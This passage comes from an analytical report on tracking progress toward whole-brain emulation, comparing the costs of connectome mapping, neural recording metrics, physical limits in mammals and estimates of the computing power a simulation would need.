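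The number of individuals matters because one map cannot show how much brains vary. Berg and colleagues found 262 cell types only in the male fly and 69 only in females. Because only one male map is finished, wiring alone cannot show which of the 262 are typical of males and which are peculiar to that fly. The team also had evidence from two genes that control sexual development, but most differences between individuals have no such marker. Even the ten worms include both sexes and five stages of development, so few of them share both sex and stage.

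Zebrafish are the clearest case of imaged tissue being mistaken for a finished map. *Fish Fire&Wire*, the Janelia research campus's page for its project with Harvard and Google, announces the first whole-brain connectome of a vertebrate. The same page describes the work as incomplete, with annotators partway through about 35 person-years of proofreading. That is about half an hour for each of some 140,000 neurons, similar to the fly. Schons expected the full map in 2026, but in September Januszewski and Jain were still calling the fully proofread version upcoming. The count of finished zebrafish brains should therefore be zero, although the project is well advanced and includes a recording of activity across the same animal's brain, which no fly map has.

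Janelia releases the unfinished map as numbered snapshots and asks researchers to state which one they used. Trackers could record the share proofread in each snapshot, which would show the pace of the work long before the finish date. They would first have to choose a total neuron count, because estimates for the larval zebrafish range from about 100,000 (Zanichelli and colleagues) to 121,000 (the FlyWire post) and 140,000 (Janelia). A team that had proofread 100,000 neurons could report anything from 71% to 100%, depending on the total it used.

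The mouse map has not grown since 2025. The next target is 10 mm³ around the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Google Research puts this volume at 2–3% of the mouse brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain still described mapping a portion of the mouse brain as a future project, so the cubic millimetre appears to be the largest mouse map so far. Sources differ on how many neurons that map contains. *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, gives 200,000, probably because that figure includes other cells.

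### How much data a scan produces

The storage a scan needs is

storage = (tissue volume ÷ voxel volume) × bytes per voxel.

Scanning a 440 mm³ mouse brain with voxels 10 nm on each side would produce 4.4 × 10^17 voxels, or 440 petabytes at one byte per voxel. The Wellcome Trust's estimate is close to this, at about 500 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 1 exabyte for a mouse brain and 2–2.8 zettabytes for a human brain. Both figures are about twice what one byte per voxel would give, which would fit two bytes per voxel.

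We can check the formula against the mouse sample. Superinteressante reports that the team cut it into 25,000 layers, which makes each about 40 nm thick, and that the data fill 1.6 petabytes. At one byte per voxel, each voxel has a volume of 625 nm³, so a voxel 40 nm thick is about 4 nm across. The Harvard zebrafish scan described below also used 4 nm pixels, so the figures are plausible. The human sample had the same volume and took up 1.4 petabytes, according to BetaNews (2024).

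Halving the width of a voxel multiplies the storage by eight, so a different assumption about voxel size can greatly change a published estimate even when the technology stays the same. Petabytes are also a poor indicator of progress, because a team can produce more data by imaging the same tissue more finely. Zanichelli and colleagues report that compression can reduce the data by up to 128-fold, which would bring an exabyte down to about 8 petabytes, although anyone tracking progress would want to know whether the tracing software still worked as well on the compressed images.

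### Cost per finished neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. This 165-fold fall equals 7.4 halvings over the roughly 39 years since 1986, or one every 5.3 years on average.

A chart in the summary of their report shows the cost falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. Going from $100 to $1 takes 6.6 halvings, so the cost would have to halve every nine months for five years, seven times the historical pace. The chart also marks the prices at which a mouse connectome would cost $1 billion and a human one $100 billion. These work out to about $14 and $1.16 per neuron, based on 70 million neurons in a mouse brain and 86 billion in a human one. The table shows when the cost would reach each price if it kept halving every 5.3 years from 2025.

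| Goal | Starting cost | Price needed | Fall needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse for $1 billion | $100 | $14 | 7-fold | 2040 |
| Mouse for $1 billion, starting from the rodent cost | $1,000 | $14 | 70-fold | 2057 |
| Human for $100 billion | $100 | $1.16 | 86-fold | 2059 |
| $1 per neuron | $100 | $1 | 100-fold | 2060 |

These dates are based on very little data. The series consists of three large projects, on the worm, the fly and the zebrafish, plus experts' estimates of current costs. The halving time would be 6.1 years if the latest cost were $200, and 4.7 years if the latest cost were $50.

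The three projects also involved different animals. At $16,500 per neuron, the worm map cost about $5 million in total. At $100 per neuron, a zebrafish map costs about $10 million, which fits Schons's figure of more than $10 million for the aligned zebrafish data. The total cost doubled while the number of neurons rose more than 300-fold. Better technology made this possible, but part of the fall in cost per neuron must come from spreading fixed costs over far more neurons. Publishing the cost per cubic millimetre alongside the cost per neuron would help to separate the effect of technology from the effect of scale.

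The series is most misleading for mammals. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, ten times the full cost per neuron in a small animal. Starting the projection from $1,000 delays the date of a $1 billion mouse connectome from 2040 to 2057. The $1,000 figure is itself disputed. It implies that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, while the Wellcome Trust estimated $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

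Schons makes clear that the projection to $1 therefore depends on automated proofreading. His main evidence is PATHFINDER, a Google tool that uses a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons to assess whether a proposed join looks like part of a real neuron. He reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That would bring the cost of proofreading a mouse brain down to about $90–260 million on the Wellcome Trust's figures, or $875 million on Schons's own rodent figure, which is most of the billion. Either would be a huge improvement, but the estimate depends heavily on what it actually costs to proofread one mouse neuron today.

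Imaging then becomes a large part of the total cost. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, or about $3–4 per neuron, so the cost per neuron would exceed $1 even if proofreading were free. A human brain has 2,300 to 3,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same price per cubic millimetre, imaging it would cost between about $450 billion and $1 trillion, several times the $100 billion threshold. Schons estimated about $100 billion for the first human connectome by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000, which is closer to the ratio of neurons than to the ratio of volumes.

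A cost of $1 per neuron is plausible for flies and fish, where Schons expects further connectomes to cost a few hundred thousand dollars each. For mammals, it requires cheaper imaging as well as automatic proofreading. Zimmer (2025), in the *New York Times*, put a full mouse map decades or centuries away with current methods, while Schons sees a path to one in about five years for $100 million if three new methods (PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes) work at scale.

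### Expansion, barcodes and X-rays

Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate details closer together than about 200 nm, which is too coarse for tracing neurons. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the polymer swell and stretch the tissue. When the tissue reaches twenty times its original width, details that were 10 nm apart are 200 nm apart, so a light microscope can separate them.

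Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion microscopy has achieved a resolution of about 20 nm in mouse cortex, enough to trace all the neurons in a sample. Other groups have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution. A tracker should follow the largest volume that a single project has both imaged and traced at synaptic resolution, rather than treat these separate results as one achievement.

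Scanned volume should be recorded as the tissue's volume before expansion. Tissue expanded to 20 times its original width has 8,000 times its original volume, so a mouse brain would swell to about 3.5 litres. An imaging speed measured in expanded tissue would overstate progress by a factor of 8,000.

Protein barcodes could make proofreading easier. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. Software can match two fragments by their barcodes even when the fibre joining them is not visible in the images. If each of k proteins independently has an even chance of appearing in a neuron, two neurons share a barcode with probability 1/2^k. With 10 proteins, a fragment compared against 1,000 other neurons would match about one of them by accident. With 20, the chance of any accidental match falls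 to about 0.1%. Real barcodes will be less reliable, because some neurons will produce no barcode and some barcodes will be misread. Useful indicators would be the share of neurons with a readable barcode and the share of matches that are wrong.

X-rays pass through much thicker pieces of tissue than electrons do, so researchers could cut far fewer slices and have fewer seams to align. However, X-ray imaging is less mature than electron microscopy. Using synchrotrons, large particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, researchers have imaged whole brains in enough detail to see cells. In separate laboratory work, they have achieved a resolution finer than 40 nm, enough to make out individual synapses. Tracing the thinnest nerve fibres would probably need even finer resolution.

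### Counting molecules

Expansion microscopy can also show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. Researchers can stain expanded tissue with dyes that attach to particular proteins to see which receptors and chemical messengers each neuron has. This detail may matter as much as the cost of scanning for any emulation that needs more than wiring.

Scans still label very few kinds of molecule. Harvard has released a second zebrafish scan, Fish1, described in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025). It combines electron microscopy with labels for two genes, one marking neurons that excite others and the other marking neurons that inhibit them. The labels appear in 26,915 and 14,510 cells respectively, together about 22% of the 187,053 cell bodies in the scan. That total includes cells in the spinal cord and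 ganglia, and probably many that are not neurons, so the share of brain neurons with a label may be higher.

An indicator of molecular detail should give the number of kinds of molecule and the share of neurons labelled, and separate measurements from predictions. In the male fly, software predicted each neuron's chemical messenger from the electron microscope images, so a model that used those predictions would include the software's mistakes. No one yet knows how many kinds of molecule an emulation needs. Schons warns that it could be hundreds, in which case two labels in a fifth of the cells would be very little progress.

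## Measuring the recording of brain activity

A connectome can show that neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, but not whether it takes one spike from A or twenty to make B fire. Molecular labels narrow the range but don't determine the number, so modellers have to get it from recordings of living neurons.

Researchers have to record brain activity as it happens in a living animal, whereas they can spend years imaging dead tissue to map a brain. With every current recording method, they give up some combination of the number of neurons recorded, speed, duration and the animal's freedom of movement.

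### Electrodes, calcium imaging and voltage imaging

| Method | Most neurons at once | Speed | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Several thousand | Every spike, to the millisecond | Sparse sampling along the probe's track; displaced tissue |
| Calcium imaging | About 1 million (mouse cortex) | Usually 1–30 images a second | Misses many single spikes; head usually fixed for the largest recordings |
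| Voltage imaging | Tens of thousands (zebrafish larva) | Fast enough to follow spikes | Weak signals; short recordings |

Electrodes pick up the voltage just outside neurons. The leading type, the Neuropixels probe, is a thin silicon needle with thousands of recording sites. Each site picks up several neurons, and each neuron is picked up by several sites, so researchers use software to work out which spikes came from which cell, a step called spike sorting. The probes can stay in place for weeks while the animal moves around.

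*Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded activity from more than 6,000 sites in one mouse. This is a count of sites, which is easy to mistake for a count of neurons. The sites were not all recorded at once, because the probes read only hundreds of channels at a time and switch between sites.

Electrodes also miss neurons that rarely fire. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) points out that spike sorting favours neurons with large or frequent spikes. In some brain areas, up to 90% of certain types of neuron may fire less than once every ten seconds. A short electrode recording could miss most of these neurons, and the resulting count would not show how many were missed.

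Calcium imaging is slow partly because of its chemistry, a limit that a faster camera does not remove. Calcium rises within a millisecond of a spike but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) reported that the indicator proteins of the time could separate spikes only in neurons firing below about 50–100 times a second.

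In voltage imaging, a neuron's glow follows its voltage directly. The method could eventually combine the speed of electrodes with the reach of calcium imaging, but the signals are faint and the recordings are brief. Tokunaga and colleagues recorded the voltage of individual neurons in the worm for 30 to 60 seconds per animal.

### Counting recorded neurons

The oldest indicator in this field is the number of neurons recorded at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the number had doubled about every 7.4 years. They expected recordings to reach about 1,000 neurons within 15 years if the trend continued.

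Musacchio judges that this forecast largely held. However, it looks too cautious. Marblestone and colleagues gave a figure of about 250 neurons for electrode recordings in 2013, and Zanichelli and colleagues gave a figure of several thousand in 2025. If "several thousand" means 3,000, the number rose twelvefold in 12 years and doubled every 3.3 years. Two data points are too few to establish a trend reliably, but more careful fits also give a faster pace than the original one.

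| Estimate | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | Electrodes and some early imaging | 7.4 years |
| Stevenson's later update | Not specified | 6 years |
| Stevenson's reanalysis, 2021 | Depends on the model | 4.5–5.6 years |
| xcorr, constant growth | Electrodes | 4.5 years |
| xcorr, accelerating growth | Electrodes | 3.6 years |
| xcorr, imaging | Optical methods | Just under 2 years |

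The last three rows, and the report of Stevenson's two revisions, come from xcorr's blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). The post used data released by Urai and colleagues, so much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the neuron count, which gives a two-neuron study from the 1950s as much weight as a modern one. The blog's method gives more weight to larger counts, and recent growth has been faster. Its imaging estimate is the least certain, since the author had to set one of the model's parameters by hand and warned that new data could change the result a lot.

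Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* continues the electrode series and provides its data and code for download. The lab asks readers to email any missing studies. Few indicators of progress toward emulation are this easy to check, but the series covers only electrodes, so it leaves out the largest recordings.

Understanding grows more slowly than the number of neurons recorded. Stevenson and Kording tested models that predict one neuron's spikes partly from the activity of the other recorded neurons. In data from motor and visual cortex, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, so going from 100 neurons to 1,000 would improve the predictions about as much as going from 10 to 100. At one doubling every 7.4 years, each tenfold increase takes about 25 years. Stevenson and Kording expected the gains to level off once a recording included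 most of a neuron's inputs.

### The information rate

A count of neurons treats one image a second as equal to a record of every spike. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore adapted the data of Urai and colleagues into an information rate:

information rate = neurons recorded at once × effective samples per second, up to 200.

By this measure, recordings have improved about a hundredfold since 2008. That is 6.6 doublings in 17 years, or one every 2.6 years.

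Coverage by neurons can differ greatly from coverage by information rate. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 of a worm's 300 neurons, or 50%, at 1.7 samples a second. Their information rate was 255 (150 × 1.7), about 0.4% of the worm's maximum of 60,000 (300 neurons × 200 samples a second).

The two measures can rank recordings of the zebrafish larva in different orders. The table uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for four microscopes and a total of 100,000 neurons, which gives a ceiling of 20 million samples a second.

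| Recording | Neurons | Samples per second | Share of neurons | Share of information ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet, 2013 | 80,000 | 1 | 80% | 0.40% |
| Two-photon, 2021 | 52,000 | 1 | 52% | 0.26% |
| DaXi, 2022 | 40,000 | 3.3 | 40% | 0.66% |
| SCAPE, 2019 | 6,000 | 25.75 | 6% | 0.77% |

SCAPE has the highest information rate, although it records only 6% of the neurons. The rate is the number of neurons multiplied by the recording speed, which assumes that higher speed can make up for missing neurons. But a modeller cannot replace a missing neuron with more frequent recordings of its neighbour. Anyone tracking progress should therefore publish the number of neurons and the speed alongside the information rate.

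The measure needs some cap on the sampling rate. Researchers sample electrodes 10,000 to 40,000 times a second to tell neurons apart by the shape of their spikes, but most of these samples add little information about when the neurons fired. Without a cap, a recording of 3,000 neurons sampled 10,000 times a second would score 30 million, while a recording of a million neurons imaged once a second would score 1 million. With the cap, the electrode recording scores 600,000.

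It is less clear whether the cap should be 200 samples a second. Marblestone and colleagues wanted 1,000, because some neurons fire 500 times a second or faster and because exact spike timing can affect learning. Raising the cap to 1,000 would multiply every electrode score by five and leave the slow imaging scores unchanged, so the choice of cap affects which technology appears to be ahead.

For the worm, 200 samples a second is probably too high, because most of its neurons seem to signal through gradual changes in voltage. A signal can in principle be reconstructed from samples taken at slightly more than twice its highest frequency. If the worm's neural signals contained no frequencies above 5 cycles a second, about 10 samples a second would be enough. The ceiling would then fall to 3,000, and the coverage of the Atanas study would rise from 0.4% to 8.5%. But some worm neurons fire spikes,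 and researchers have not established their typical firing rates across the nervous system. Until they do, 200 is acceptable for comparing recordings over time, but 0.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of the worm's activity that has been captured.

The name is also slightly misleading, because the measure counts samples. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a neuron firing at random five times a second produces about 45 bits of information a second, even when sampled 1,000 times a second. Most of the samples show only that the neuron is silent.

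### The best coverage in each organism

| Organism | Neurons recorded at once | Share of neurons | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 150 | 50% | Head only |
| Zebrafish larva | About 80,000 | 80% | Head held still in gel |
| Fruit fly, adult | Tens of thousands | Between 7% and 70% | Range too vague to track |
| Mouse | About 1 million | 1.4% | Cortex only |
| Human | Small clinical samples | Close to zero | Recorded only in clinical settings |

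These figures come from the 2025 report. Zanichelli and colleagues kept the worm and zebrafish percentages in the final edition of January 2026, and still counted no organism as having a whole-brain recording. A month later, Musacchio also wrote that whole-brain recording of spikes did not yet exist in any straightforward form.

The 50% figure for the worm depends on what counts as its brain. About half of its neurons are in the head, so Atanas and colleagues may have recorded most of what some biologists would call the brain. The zebrafish figure would be 57% using Janelia's total of 140,000 neurons. Measuring coverage by volume gives another figure, since the 52,000 neurons in the two-photon recording were spread through 80% of the brain.

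Recordings can also improve without covering many more neurons. The first whole-brain imaging of the worm followed about 100 neurons in an immobilised animal, according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*. Atanas and colleagues recorded only about 50% more neurons, but did so in freely crawling worms.

### Duration, movement and chemistry

The Atanas study recorded each worm for 16 minutes, or 0.08% of its lifespan of about two weeks. The recordings from roughly 60 worms total about 1,000 minutes. They help to show how worms in general behave, but not how one worm's nervous system changes over a day as it learns. Zanichelli and colleagues find that recordings in every organism are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than its lifespan.

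Holding an animal's head still changes the brain activity being recorded. Urai and colleagues review experiments in mice where movements, including fidgets unrelated to the task, accounted for more of the brain's activity than the task did. A model fitted to restrained animals may therefore do badly when it has to control a body. Zebrafish larvae are especially hard to film in motion because they can swim at 10 cm a second and turn at nearly two revolutions a second. Some teams move the imaging chamber to keep the fish in view, but this makes the fish swim less, and more slowly.

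The same review also notes that the activity of large groups of neurons often rises and falls together, so a few underlying patterns account for most of the activity relevant to behaviour. If 150 neurons mostly follow five patterns, their recordings constrain a model much less than 150 independent signals would. Longer recordings in more varied conditions may then be more useful than recording more neurons.

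None of these recordings shows most of the brain's chemical signals. Researchers have made fluorescent sensors for a few of the hundreds of signals. In the worm, they have identified 461 pairings of a neuropeptide with a receptor it can act on, but these pairings do not show when a neuron releases the neuropeptide. The number of chemical signals that researchers can record in a living animal should be a separate indicator.

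### Stimulating neurons

If neuron A always fires just before neuron B, a recording cannot show whether A drives B or a third neuron drives both. Two models could fit the recording equally well but behave differently if something disturbed the network. Researchers can test directly whether A drives B by making A fire and observing B. They do this with optogenetics, in which they engineer neurons to respond to light.

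In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi and colleagues stimulated single neurons across much of the worm's head while imaging the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, partly because many fast effects seemed to depend on chemicals released outside synapses.

The atlas also lists cases that match earlier work. For example, stimulating the neuron ASH excited the neuron AVA, as two other groups had found with electrodes and with calcium imaging. These are selected cases of agreement, so they support the method but don't give its error rate.

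The share of neuron pairs tested would make a good indicator. Because one neuron may affect another without being affected in return, each direction counts separately, so 300 neurons have 300 × 299, or 89,700, ordered pairs. The atlas covers about 26% of them. The count should include pairs where stimulation had no effect, since a model has to reproduce those too. The indicator should also record how often researchers repeated each test and under what conditions, because a neuron may respond differently in a hungry animal.

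The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, but researchers who can image the whole brain each time could test every pair by stimulating each neuron once. At 30 seconds per stimulation, a worm would take 2.5 hours, a zebrafish larva 35 days and a mouse 67 years. The zebrafish experiment would outlast the week or two in which the larva is transparent enough for good imaging, so researchers would have to combine results from several fish or stimulate many neurons at once. Even a complete set of pairs would not show what happens when two neurons fire together.

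### Physical limits in mammals

Extending the trends to the mouse's 70 million neurons gives very different dates, depending on the method and the doubling time. The table starts from 2025.

| Starting point | Doubling time | All mouse neurons recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging, 1 million neurons | 2 years | 2037 |
| Imaging, 1 million neurons | 7.4 years | 2070 |
| Electrodes, 3,000 neurons | 3.6 years | 2077 |
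| Electrodes, 3,000 neurons | 7.4 years | 2132 |

Urai and colleagues' own 2021 extrapolation gave a range almost as wide, from two decades to a century. The 2037 date is the least reliable because it depends on the remaining 69 million neurons being as easy to reach as the first million, which were all in the cortex, at the surface of the brain. It is also a date for a recording that may be too slow to show individual spikes.

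Brain tissue scatters light, which limits how deep optical imaging can reach. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that ordinary imaging with visible light works to a depth of a few hundred micrometres, and imaging with certain infrared wavelengths to 1 or 2 mm. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep. Two-photon microscopes can image deeper tissue because they use infrared light to make the indicator glow, but this light heats the brain.

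They put the safe limit for a mouse brain at about 40 milliwatts, enough to warm it by 2°C. A two-photon microscope needs at least one laser pulse per neuron for every image. With pulses of 0.1 nanojoules, about 100 million neurons (the mouse's total, rounded up) and 1,000 images a second, the power is

10^8 × 1,000 × 10^−10 joules = 10 watts,

or 250 times the limit. The same figures put a ceiling on the information rate. Dividing 40 milliwatts by 0.1 nanojoules gives 400 million samples a second, or 2.9% of the 14 billion needed to sample every mouse neuron 200 times a second. Researchers could use that allowance to record 2 million neurons at 200 samples a second, or all 70 million at just under six.

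Better indicators would raise this ceiling. Marblestone and colleagues thought that quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb two photons far more readily than proteins do, might work with pulses of about a picojoule, a hundred times weaker. That would raise the ceiling to 40 billion samples a second, more than enough. They also considered placing light sources inside the brain and using indicators that glow without a laser. Their heat limit is a rough estimate and probably too strict. Short recordings could also exceed it, because the brain takes two or three minutes to warm up. But real experiments may need several pulses per neuron. The energy used per neuron per image would be a useful measure of progress, because it shows how close imaging is to the limit.

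Electrodes with their amplifiers outside the skull avoid the heating problem, but researchers would need millions of them to record every neuron in a mouse brain. A spike's signal fades by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 28 micrometres. If a spike right next to the electrode is 100 times stronger than the noise, the electrode can detect neurons up to 28 × ln(100), or about 130 micrometres, away. Making the electrode ten times more sensitive extends this only to about 190 micrometres. About 130,000 electrodes could therefore detect every neuron in a mouse brain, but each would pick up about 800 neurons at once. Spike sorting could separate about ten at best, which raises the number of electrodes needed to 7.5 million, or 15,000 probes that each read 500 sites at a time.

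Marblestone and colleagues did not think the volume of the wires ruled this out, and Urai and colleagues accept that electrically recording every neuron in a mammal's cortex may be possible in principle. Still, neither trend line accounts for the difficulty of getting the hardware into a living brain without damaging it. A forecast for mammals should show the physical limits next to the extrapolation and identify the new technology needed to overcome them. It should also include a version in which researchers infer most neurons' activity from structure instead of recording it.

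## Measuring computing power and the size of simulations

Once researchers have a map of a brain and enough recordings to set a model's parameters, they need a computer that can run the model. Computing power is the easiest part of emulation to forecast, because manufacturers publish the speed of their machines and the trends go back decades. How much an emulation needs is much less certain, since it depends on the model's level of detail.

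### Estimating the demand

The usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = entities × operations per entity per step × steps per second.

The entities are whatever the model has most of. For a spiking model of a human brain (level 4), Sandberg and Bostrom count synapses. They assume 10^15 synapses, ten operations to update each one, and 1,000 steps per second:

10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s.

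Their table gives 10^18, but its entries imply 10^19. With Schons's low estimate of 260 trillion synapses, the product is 2.6 × 10^18, which is between those two figures.

At level 5, electrophysiology, the model divides each neuron into compartments, short stretches of the cell that each have their own voltage. With 10,000 compartments in each of 10^11 neurons, there are 10^15 entities. Each takes 1,000 operations per step, at 10,000 steps per second:

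10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s.

However, the table labels the 1,000 as operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21. An appendix to the roadmap gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for a model with the same number of compartments, apparently because it counts 1,200 operations per second, although the neuron model needs about that many per millisecond. The roadmap can therefore be read as giving three figures for much the same model, the highest about 8,000 times the lowest. Anyone publishing a demand estimate should write out all three factors with their units.

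The computing power required depends as much on the programming method as on the level of detail. The formula assumes that the computer updates every synapse at every step, but a simple synapse needs no updating until a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second on average, an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, needs 10^15 × 10 × 1 = 10^16 operations per second for the synapses, a thousandth of the original figure. At ten spikes a second, the saving falls to a hundredfold. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect savings of a few orders of magnitude, but they warn that keeping track of the events adds overhead. Detailed neuron models benefit less because their voltages change continuously.

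An emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating an environment convincing to all the human senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, less than 0.1% of the lower spiking estimate.

### The intersection method

Sandberg and Bostrom's bounds on the arrival date come from the intersection method, which finds the year when the rising line of computing that a fixed budget buys crosses the demand. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every D years, then

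date = starting year + D × log₁₀(demand ÷ computing the budget buys in the starting year).

The roadmap uses two trends. The supercomputer trend starts from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million in 2008 and ran at 10^15 FLOP/s. That is about 10 million FLOP/s per dollar, and D is 3.7 years. The trend for commodity (ordinary, mass-produced) computers starts from 2.3 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, with D at about 6.4 years. For a budget of $1 million and a demand of 10^18 FLOP/s, the roadmap gives 2019 on the supercomputer trend and 2042 on the commodity trend. It also gives 2019 as the year when $1 million would buy the required memory, which it estimates at 8,000 terabytes.

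The roadmap's own formula gives 2026 for the first of these dates, not 2019, if the budget is $1 million. At Roadrunner's price, $1 million bought 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008, and reaching 10^18 takes five tenfold increases, or 18.5 years. The 2019 date is right for a budget of $100 million, which was the price of Roadrunner. The supercomputer date for electrophysiology has the same problem, but the commodity dates do fit a budget of $1 million.

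### How the 2008 dates have held up

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer of this class. At that price, a dollar bought about 2.9 billion FLOP/s. The roadmap's supercomputer trend predicted about 220 billion for 2024, 75 times too high, while the commodity trend predicted 1.1 billion, somewhat too low.

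From Roadrunner to El Capitan, computing per dollar grew tenfold about every 6.5 years. The last column below extends that rate from 2024.

| Model of a human brain | Demand (FLOP/s) | Roadmap, supercomputer | Same formula at $1 million | Roadmap, commodity | Extended from El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2026 | 2042 | 2041 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2041 | 2068 | 2067 |

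The 2019 date was wrong on either reading. In 2024, $1 million bought about 0.3% of the computing required, and $100 million bought less than a third. The commodity date of 2042 still looks reasonable, although the corrected demand of 10^19 would move the 2041 date in the last column to about 2047. This check uses only two machines and a typical price, so it could easily be wrong by several years.

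The supercomputer trend went wrong because the 3.7-year figure came from a list of the world's 500 fastest computers, which does not include prices. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that these machines were gaining speed partly by adding processors, which costs more money. Forecasters should therefore not use speed records to predict what a fixed budget will buy.

El Capitan's figure is for the 64-bit numbers standard in scientific computing. Chips built for AI are much faster with 16-bit numbers, which may be precise enough for some brain models. The AI company xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or about 10^15 per chip. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s would take 1,000 such chips. A $1 million budget would allow $1,000 per chip, a small fraction of the price, so the 2019 date is wrong at 16 bits too.

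The memory forecast was also too optimistic. The forecast price of $1 million for 8,000 terabytes works out to 12.5 cents per gigabyte, but ordinary memory modules still cost dollars per gigabyte.

The 2060s dates for electrophysiology also have the weakness of assuming that engineers will find a way past a predicted limit on computer performance. The roadmap cites a 2004 study that expected heat to become the main obstacle for large computers, with performance levelling off between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s. Emulation at the electrophysiology level would need 10^22 FLOP/s.

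### Memory and the links between processors

In the finished edition of the 2025 report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain requires 5–10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1–2 terabytes of memory, and a human brain about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1–3 petabytes (thousands of terabytes). Their computing speed for a human brain matches the corrected product from the 2008 table. Both figures come from counting operations in fairly simple models, so their agreement does not show that such models are detailed enough.

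The preprint's estimate for the mouse was only about 10^14 FLOP/s, with the same memory. The difference may come from how often the program updates the synapses. A mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or roughly 3,000 per neuron. Updating each one every 0.1 milliseconds, with two to five operations per update, gives the higher figure. The lower figure amounts to 0.3–4 million FLOP/s per neuron, which is too little to update every synapse that often but enough for an event-driven program.

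The preprint's simplest scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which add up their inputs, lose charge over time and fire at a threshold. The more complex scenario has five compartments per neuron and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither includes the long-term changes in synapses needed for learning. The estimates also leave out the computing needed to fit a model to data, which Zanichelli and colleagues say is too variable to estimate.

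Memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips have been identified as the main bottlenecks for brain simulation. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of the links 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates make processing about 240 times faster, memory access about 10 times and the links about 5 times. Processors therefore spend more and more of their time waiting for data.

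The size of this effect can be estimated for LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that runs the brain simulator described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Each LineShine processor performs about 60 trillion FLOP/s and has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 4 terabytes per second. The table shows how many of these processors simulating a mouse brain would take if the program read the whole model every 0.1 milliseconds.

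| Requirement | Calculation | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model in fast memory | 1–2 TB ÷ 32 GB | 31–63 |
| Do the arithmetic | 5–10 × 10^15 ÷ 6 × 10^13 | 83–167 |
| Read the model 10,000 times a second | 10,000–20,000 TB/s ÷ 4 TB/s | 2,500–5,000 |

Reading the data requires about thirty times as many processors as doing the arithmetic. Memory capacity looks like a smaller problem than reading speed, even for a human brain, since El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would already hold the model. An event-driven program reads far less data, but it has to read synapses scattered across memory, which is slower than reading them in order.

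The links between processors have a similar problem with small messages. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average spike message is 357 bytes, but the links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, these messages would use about 4% of the capacity of a link that needs 8,000-byte packets. The team therefore bundled spikes travelling in the same direction and used the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send messages early. These changes made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than standard methods did.

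Even so, the simulation sustained 24.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1.1% of the hardware's peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. Some of this gap is harmless, because a program that skips idle synapses has less arithmetic to do. But a forecast that divides a demand estimate by peak speed could be badly wrong. If a model could use only 1% of the peak, it would need a hundred times more hardware than the forecast assumes. With a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years, that would make the forecast date 13 years later. Trackers should publish the sustained speed of real brain simulations alongside the peak.

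### Energy per emulated brain

The slowdown of a simulation is the number of seconds the computer takes to produce one second of brain activity. The energy cost is then

energy per second of brain activity = power of the machine × slowdown.

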